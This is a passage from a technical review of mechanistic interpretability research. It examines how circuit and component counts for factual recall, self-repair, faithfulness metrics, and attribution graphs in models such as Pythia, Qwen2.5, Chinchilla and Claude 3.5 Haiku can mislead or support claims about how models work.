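They also found direct evidence that larger models recall rarer material. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median tended to fall as model size increased (rank correlation −0.79).

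The study did not include Pythia and tested only scholarly references in English. It was also observational, so it can't show that topic frequency causes better recall. One of its authors co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other authors compared the service's verdicts with human ratings and found 94% agreement. Still, the results make it likely that the facts Pythia-6.9B recalls include rarer ones than those Pythia-1.4B recalls.

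This could help explain the low count of four heads. If a rare fact's signal barely exceeds the interference, ablating a few heads may stop the model from recalling it, whereas recall of a common fact could survive many ablations. A lower count would then mean that recall was fragile, not that the circuit was cleaner. Venkatesh's results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it. A test would require counts for rare and common facts in the same model.

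Selecting facts is a bigger problem for recall than selecting prompts is for IOI or induction, because models of different sizes can often do the same IOI prompts but differ in which facts they can recall. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* that cutting a model's size by more than 30% substantially reduced its recall of facts, while a cut of 60 to 70% left its ability to use information in the prompt largely intact. The pattern held when they removed weights from a model and when they compared separately trained models, and their Pythia results agreed.

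### What one ablation removes in Qwen2.5

Each ablation in Pythia removes one head. In Qwen2.5, according to Venkatesh, ablating a key-value head disables the query heads that share it. Each ablation therefore disables seven query heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and six in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The software's design makes this easy to overlook. Venkatesh used TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models. According to its documentation page, *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, the library stores one copy of the keys and values for each key-value head and repeats it for the query heads only when it calculates their attention and outputs. Setting the stored values to zero therefore affects every query head that shares them.

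The lists of important heads show the effect. For IOI, the top five in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share the second key-value head. The top five are heads 1 to 5 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B and heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and each of these sets also shares a single key-value head. Each list therefore probably contains the same ablation five times.

Counting query heads narrows the gap between the families. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the comparison on shared facts becomes 50 heads against 6, a factor of 8 instead of 50. As a share of the model it stays large, at 13% against 1.8%. (The share is the same whether the unit is 6 of 336 query heads or 1 of 56 key-value heads.)

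At about 7 billion parameters, the comparison again depends on which facts are tested. If the single bottleneck in Qwen2.5-7B is one key-value head, it covers 7 query heads, or 0.9% of the total. The count for Pythia-6.9B is 93 heads on the shared facts but only 4, or 0.4%, on its own facts. A model with multi-head attention can therefore appear at least as concentrated as one with grouped-query attention. This shows that the choice of facts can outweigh the effect Venkatesh attributes to architecture, but not that Pythia is more concentrated, because the two percentages come from different facts.

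A like-for-like count is technically simple. Researchers could ablate each query head's output after the attention step, when TransformerLens has a separate result for every head. The library also has a setting that gives each query head its own copy of the keys and values (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py*). If ablating a single query head made recall collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the claim that recall is concentrated would be much stronger.

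The discrepancy in the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B affects another of Venkatesh's claims, that recall suddenly collapses to a single bottleneck above a critical size. If the model needs eight ablations, the count falls sharply between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If it needs only one, the circuit is already as concentrated as the measure allows, so the count doesn't fall.

One possible cause is the grouping of query heads. A list could include all seven heads from one group before any from another, so its first eight entries would amount to only two distinct ablations. Whatever the right number, three models, with one below the supposed threshold and two above it, are too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual change or a peculiarity of the smallest model.

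### Grouped-query attention or the Qwen family

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in much more than their attention. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, while Pythia was trained on 300 billion. Their training methods and tokenizers also differ, as do the prompts Venkatesh used. The number of active heads in OLMo-7B almost quadrupled during training, so the amount of training alone could account for a large difference between the two families.

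Evidence from a third model family, Llama, counts against grouped-query attention as a sufficient cause. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers 17 models, including Llama models that also use grouped-query attention. It uses causal tracing, restoring the output of one layer's attention or MLP block at a time at the subject's last token.

| Models | Attention | Where restoration helped most |
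|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Multi-head | Early MLP blocks |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped-query | Early MLP blocks |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 14B | Grouped-query | Early attention |

The researchers also found that the effect of attention was heavily concentrated in one early layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but more evenly spread across layers in Llama 3.2 1B, as in GPT-2 XL. They conclude that neither the type of attention, the number of heads, the width of the MLP blocks nor the size of the vocabulary can explain the differences by itself.

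Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further mostly kept the original model's pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from each family's original training or design. In one exception, Llama 3.2 3B also relied on early attention when the researchers blocked attention and MLP outputs instead of restoring them. The measurements are per layer, so they don't show how many heads a Llama model needs for recall.

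The restoration results give another reason to doubt the bottleneck in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh places it in layer 0, but attention had its strongest effect in the fourth layer in the restoration test. Cutting out attention in that layer reduced the effect of restoration by only 8%, while cutting out the most important MLP layer reduced it by 84%. The tests measure different things, so both results can be right, but the restoration results are not evidence that recall depends on attention in layer 0 alone.

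*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* also suggests a Qwen effect on another task, comparing numbers, in models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few localized attention heads supplied the signal for the task. Models from other families did the task in qualitatively different ways.

A better test would change only the attention. Ainslie and colleagues' 2023 method could be used for this. It converts a trained model from multi-head to grouped-query attention by merging keys and values, then training the model a little more. Researchers could count heads before and after the conversion, and compare the result with a copy that had the same extra training but kept its original attention. For now, Venkatesh's data support a difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 more strongly than an effect of grouped-query attention. Venkatesh's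 paper appeared in the 2026 listings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and seems to have no published replication or reply.

### Loss of recall or general damage

In both larger Qwen models, the most important ablations for recall and for IOI are in layer 0, so they may be damaging something that every task needs.

The first layer is essential in many models. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from Pythia and GPT-2 models and measured the models' predictions on ordinary text. Deleting the first layer severely damaged the predictions, while deleting a middle layer did little harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer was crucial.

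*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found that removing layer 0 also destroyed performance on IOI in Mamba, which has no attention heads. These experiments make layer 0 a poor place to look for a circuit specific to facts, but they removed whole layers, so they don't show that one key-value head is essential.

Another design difference could explain why ablating attention in layer 0 hurts Qwen2.5 more than Pythia. Lad and colleagues point out that attention and MLP blocks run in parallel in Pythia, so the first MLP block depends only on the current token. In Qwen2.5, the first MLP block also reads the output of the attention heads in its layer. Zeroing some of those heads gives it unfamiliar input at every position, and the error spreads to later layers. GPT-2 would help test this explanation because it runs the blocks in sequence, like Qwen2.5, but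 uses multi-head attention instead of grouped-query attention. Similar damage from ablating attention in GPT-2's layer 0 would suggest that the order of the blocks matters more than the grouping of the heads.

The most direct control is to repeat the ablation on unrelated tasks. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turn this into a score. They first define "kill" as the loss of performance when a circuit is patched with values from another prompt, divided by the loss when all candidate components are patched. They then subtract the average damage to a set T of other tasks:

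$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

Suppose patching the layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B gives a kill score of 0.8 for recall. If the scores for IOI and addition are 0.9 and 0.7, the net score (0.8 minus their average) is zero, and the heads are not specific to recall. If they are 0.1 and 0, the net score is 0.75, which would be good evidence of a separable recall circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the kill score on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have grouped-query attention, but factual recall was not among their five tasks.

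A second control compares the circuit with random components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

where acc is accuracy and the random set has the same number of components of each type as the circuit. For Venkatesh's result, the random set should also come from the same layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows how much this can matter. In Pythia-160M, random sets of heads matched only by number destroyed 7% of the benefit from repeated text, but sets matched by layer as well destroyed 27%. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two key-value heads in layer 0, so the one matched control is to ablate the other. If recall collapses either way, the result says more about the layer than about a recall circuit.

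Researchers could also use resample ablation instead of zero ablation, inserting the layer-0 values from the Italy prompt into the run on the France prompt. If the model stops answering "Paris", the heads carry information about which country the prompt names. That still wouldn't show that they retrieve the capital, since early heads may only help the model recognise the name. If the model still answers "Paris" after the swap but not after zero ablation, the single bottleneck is probably a part of the model needed for any task rather than a compact circuit for facts.

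## What component counts do not reveal

Even a count that passes these controls can mislead if the model has several ways to reach the same answer. Suppose that on the France prompt heads A and B each add 3 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", nothing else contributes, and the model needs a lead of 2 to answer reliably. Ablating either head cuts the lead from 6 to 3, which is still enough, so neither head is necessary. The smallest sufficient circuit has one head, but making the answer unreliable requires ablating both. Researchers could therefore correctly report zero, one or two heads, depending on the test. The count also depends on the score. If the circuit has to preserve 80% of the lead instead of just the answer, it needs a lead of 4.8 and must include both heads.

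Now add a backup head C that contributes 3 units only when A's output is missing.

| Heads ablated | Lead without a backup head | Lead with C as backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |
| A, B and C | – | 0 |

Breaking the answer now takes three ablations. Head A appears irrelevant although it contributes half of the lead. Head C is inactive in the intact model, yet it can produce the answer alone once A is gone. A search that deletes a head whenever the lead stays at 2 or more will therefore find different circuits depending on the order in which it tests the heads. Testing A, then B, then C leaves only C, while testing C, then A, then B leaves only B. Both circuits have one head, but the first contains none of the heads that produced the answer in the intact model.

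### Self-repair

Backup behaviour like this occurs in factual recall. *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper, studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. It measured the importance of each layer's attention and MLP blocks in two ways. The direct effect is how much a block's output adds to the predicted token's logit through the final scoring step. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the block's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and later layers can respond to the change.

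Ablating a block removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later blocks, so the team expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, because later blocks changed their own contributions:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \left(\mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Here DE_j is the direct effect of block j. On one prompt, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks normally lower the predicted token's score, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

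At that rate of self-repair, a block that directly adds 1 unit appears to add only 0.3 when researchers ablate it, so a search with a fixed threshold may delete it. Compensation was incomplete, so ablation still gave some information about a block's importance. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. The experiment covered one model and ablated whole layers, so it doesn't show how many heads act as backups.

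Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied widely between tokens and was sometimes larger than the head's direct contribution.

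Part of the compensation involves no backup component. Before the final scoring step, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more:

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

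Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Adding backup heads to the circuit would not capture this effect.

Self-repair occurs at several model sizes, but this does not show that it strengthens with size. If it does strengthen, single ablations would understate the importance of more components in larger models, and circuits could appear to shrink when they had only become more redundant. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern without any ablation, in which adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families.

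### Faithfulness scores

Faithfulness scores can vary even when the circuit stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices involved in computing a score: the unit of analysis, whether to ablate components or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. The score of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small fell below zero under some combinations.

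The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the average circuit lead by the average full lead gives 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 187.5%. The circuit is perfectly faithful by the first method, even though its lead differs from the full model's on both prompts. The problem was larger for the IOI circuit, which had recovery scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts.

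One of the paper's tests of factual recall uses the circuit for athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B, from the Google DeepMind study of how the model looks up facts. Under resample ablation, the circuit chose the right sport 0% of the time, although guessing among three sports would give 33%. Resampling inserted values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit did far better under mean ablation. The DeepMind team wanted to locate the lookup rather than isolate a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute their account. But it means that the choice of ablation could change the reported size of a factual-recall circuit.

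### Many valid circuits in small networks

More than one circuit in a network can pass the same strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph as its own network, and 85 made no errors.

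Méloux and colleagues next looked for interpretations of each circuit, where an interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with the neuron's activity. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a single explanation either. They tried two different algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in a total of 159 places.

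When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These figures are too low because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a competing circuit.

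It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations per network, though the decline levelled off at about four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and the researchers could not search the earlier layers.

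### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. Each of their prompts contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. In each of four conditions, all the words came from one frequency band, and the four bands ranged from fairly rare to very common. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in Pythia's training data. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per condition, with new words each time.

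The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. But repeated searches within one band found circuits that differed almost as much as those from different bands, so the differences in edges are weak evidence that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The table measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one.

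| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Circuit accuracy those edges retain | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 27% | 14% | 97% |

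Transfer efficiency tests whether edges found for only one band serve only that band. The researchers started with the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to band b. They measured the gain in accuracy on prompts from the same band, Δ_b, and from each other condition, Δ_{b→b′}. With B conditions in all,

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b' \ne b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

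In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points elsewhere, so they showed little specialization. These edges could not do the task alone, and about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three searches for their band.

The strict core was a poor substitute for the full circuit, especially in the largest model. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions worked much better, closing at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit in the models above 70 million parameters. ACDC evidently found different paths in different searches, so requiring an edge to appear every time discarded connections that the task needed.

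Patching gave further evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into the model's run on another prompt. Models with more than 70 million parameters then gave the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with words from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on words from the two more common bands, but circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A circuit found on easy prompts may therefore be too small for harder prompts of the same task.

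Band-specific edges also had a consistent advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points when tested on their own band. The researchers consider this a by-product of resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. That argument is weak for the three largest models, where the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point under zero ablation, leaving almost no gain to compare. Under mean ablation, these models showed a larger advantage of 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant. Slight specialization therefore remains possible.

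### Testing edges or whole components

The level of the test can hide differences between circuits. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. For the strict core in Pythia-1.4b, switching from the edge-level test to the source-level test raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%.

This 85-point inflation was smaller in the other models, down to 22 points in Pythia-70m. The difference matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a source-level test can make an incomplete circuit in a large model look nearly complete while inflating the result for a small model much less.

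### A positive control and a second task

A method that never detects separate mechanisms would also have produced high transfer. To rule out this explanation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a table memorised during training. The second rule resembles a very simple form of factual recall.

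Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. This confirmed, before the circuit search began, that the rules used different components.

The researchers then applied the same procedure to the six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

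The main result also held in another 75 circuits for a second task, subject–verb agreement. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99% among the three frequency bands with matched word lengths, and edges found in at least three of five conditions retained nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

Bayat Makou and colleagues state several limits of their study. They tested one model family, two tasks and one kind of prompt variation, and relied mainly on ACDC. Three searches per condition give imprecise estimates of overlap. Their circuits do not distinguish token positions or features within a component, so specialization could exist at either level. The positive control used small models built for the purpose and doesn't show that the method would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model.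 They also do not claim that all differences between circuits are meaningless.

Their results also do not show that a model contains many independent mechanisms for copying. The variation could come from an unstable search, from several minimal subgraphs that overlap, or from separate routes in the model itself. The experiments support the first two explanations. Testing the third would require ablating several of the circuits together to see whether the model can still copy without them.

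### What a count supports

A circuit of n components that passes a sufficiency test shows only that at most n components are needed to reach the measured faithfulness on those prompts when the rest of the model is held at the chosen ablation values. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues' circuit for logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B is good evidence that a tiny share of the model's connections can support the task under their conditions, even if many other circuits would also work.

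Component counts don't determine the number of mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found dozens of different circuits for what appears to be one way of copying. They also cite work on IOI in which the same attention head carries different signals for different prompt templates, so circuits with identical components may still work differently.

A low component count is not evidence of a simple algorithm either, since the tiny XOR circuits had hundreds of interpretations. It is even weaker evidence that a person can understand the circuit, because the Google DeepMind team narrowed the lookup of athletes' sports to five MLP blocks but could not explain how they do it.

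### Counts as a cheap proxy

The best argument for component counts is that researchers can produce them quickly and apply the same procedure to many models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about ten GPU-hours per circuit, whereas the Google DeepMind team spent months studying how a model looks up athletes' sports. The circuits are also far from arbitrary, since each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to below half a per cent.

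Uniqueness may not matter for every purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. Someone who wants to compress a model for one task needs a small circuit that works, whether or not others exist.

This defence is weaker when the counts are used to compare model sizes. A biased count could still rank models correctly if the bias were the same in each, but the Pythia results suggest that it isn't. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between repeated searches fell by half and the inflation from source-level testing almost quadrupled. The counts in the earlier table of Pythia circuits are therefore less stable for the largest model than for the smallest.

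Several additional tests would make counts more informative:

- **Repeated searches.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches with fresh prompts, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keeping the edges that most searches find separates the stable part of a circuit from the rest. Reporting the range of sizes would also show whether a difference between models exceeds the noise.
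- **Transfer.** For factual recall, researchers could find one circuit with well-known countries and another with obscure ones, then test each on both sets. High transfer in both directions would suggest that differences in their edges do not reflect different mechanisms. The full model has to know all the facts, or the test can't separate a missing mechanism from a missing fact.
- **More than one faithfulness score.** Scores under both mean and resample ablation, with their spread across prompts, would show how much the count depends on the method.
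- **Joint ablation.** In the example with heads A and B, testing pairs reveals the redundancy that single ablations miss. If no single ablation breaks the answer, then no component belongs to every sufficient circuit, and at least two different circuits must exist. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, since the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b form 73,536 pairs and more than 9 million triples. Researchers could start with heads whose direct effects rise when another head is ablated, because these are the likeliest backups.

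None of these tests shows that a person can understand the circuit. To show that, researchers still have to explain what its components do and test the explanation on new prompts, as Gao and Gao did.

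## Large models studied in depth and why they are harder

Explaining what components do gets harder in larger models, though size is only one of the reasons. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, made an early attempt to explain components in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. It has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 5,200 components, 33 times as many as in GPT-2 small.

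### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The task came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions. Each prompt gave a question and four answers labelled A to D, and the model had to respond with a letter. This requires recalling which answer is right and then finding its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the choice of letter and left the retrieval of knowledge to future work, so their count does not cover factual recall.

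They first measured how much each component adds directly to the right letter's logit. If ℓ_f(x) is the amount that component f adds to the logit of letter x, its net effect is

$$\text{net}_f(x) = \ell_f(x) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{y \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \ell_f(y)$$

Subtracting the average removes components that raise all four letters equally. A component that adds 2 to B and 1 to each of the others has a net effect of 0.75 on B.

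Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 heads (0.6% of all heads) and 13 MLP blocks (16% of all blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. The team then copied the outputs of these 45 components from one prompt into the model's run on another. The model mostly switched to the first prompt's answer, which confirmed that these components largely control the choice of letter.

The whole circuit is larger than the 45 components, which were selected for writing directly to the output and whose values already reflect earlier computation. The count leaves out many MLP blocks in the early and middle layers that also seem to contribute by adding information at the positions of the letters.

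Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by what they attend to. The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's letter and copy it to the output. Some other heads attend about equally to all four letters, others attend mostly to one fixed letter, and some late heads seem to amplify information already there. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Most MLP blocks strongly promote only one or two letters.

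The hardest part was working out how the "correct letter" heads recognise the right letter. Each head compares 128-dimensional queries and keys, but Lieberum and colleagues reduced these to three dimensions without harming performance on the original questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

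Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss that a complete explanation would recover. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters A to D.

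Some of the measurements also disagreed. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually, and the team had no satisfying explanation. Self-repair may be one cause. The standard methods worked on a model of this size, but the team described its results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

### From components to features

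The Chinchilla study treated each MLP block as a single component. This hides which neurons in the block are active and what they do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, built circuits from features instead.

They found the features with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which imitates the MLP block of a single layer, it lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

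$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the MLP block's output. The matrices W_enc and W_dec are learned, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ^ℓ and the real output while penalising active features.

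Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated the method, distinguishes two ways of using the transcoder. A full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's imitation of it. A local replacement model also adds back the imitation's error on the prompt being studied. In a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest full replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. The local version always matches the original's output, because the correction adds back whatever the features miss.

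An attribution graph maps the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Attention weights and rescaling factors stay fixed at their values from the original run, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the strength of feature s and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to t. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", the edge contributes 2. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

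### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. Anthropic has not published the model's size. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt combines two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is its capital.

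The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which look like a memorised shortcut.

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce Sacramento.

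A single-fact question allows a rough comparison between models. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph, one path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another ran from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked about Jordan's sport.

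These routes resemble the relation heads and subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B, so quite different models may recall facts in broadly similar ways. The comparison doesn't show whether the circuit grew, because the researchers did not compare the number of features.

The lookup itself remained hard to explain. At the word "Jordan", the graph contained features for "Michael", for other celebrities and for unrelated things, including one that responded more strongly to "synergy". Google DeepMind's team had failed to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up an athlete's sport, and dividing the MLP blocks into features did not make the lookup simple either.

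### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before reading it. They first make all the edge weights positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

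where I is the identity matrix. If Dallas supplies half of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 40% of the input to Austin, the two-step path has a strength of 0.2. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. The default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, at the cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. Often, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain.

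The table shows how the threshold changed the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even an unpruned graph is incomplete, because error nodes have no inputs and researchers can't interpret them. In one example, completeness was 0.80 before pruning, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest originated in error nodes.

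A bigger gap is that the graphs show what information moves between positions but not why the model attends to those positions. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed features at the right answer promoting "B" but not how the model had selected that answer. The Chinchilla study could explain part of such a choice because it examined attention directly. Neither study fully explains how a model gets from recalling a fact to choosing the letter of the matching option.

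By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. When the method works, they say, they can usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting further validation. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours on average. Anthropic similarly estimates a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and says the method must improve before it can handle reasoning thousands of words long.

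### Attribution graphs for open models

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of models with public weights. It calculates the direct effects of features, tokens and errors, and lets users change features to test the graph. It works only on models that already have trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, later published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds an open library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs.

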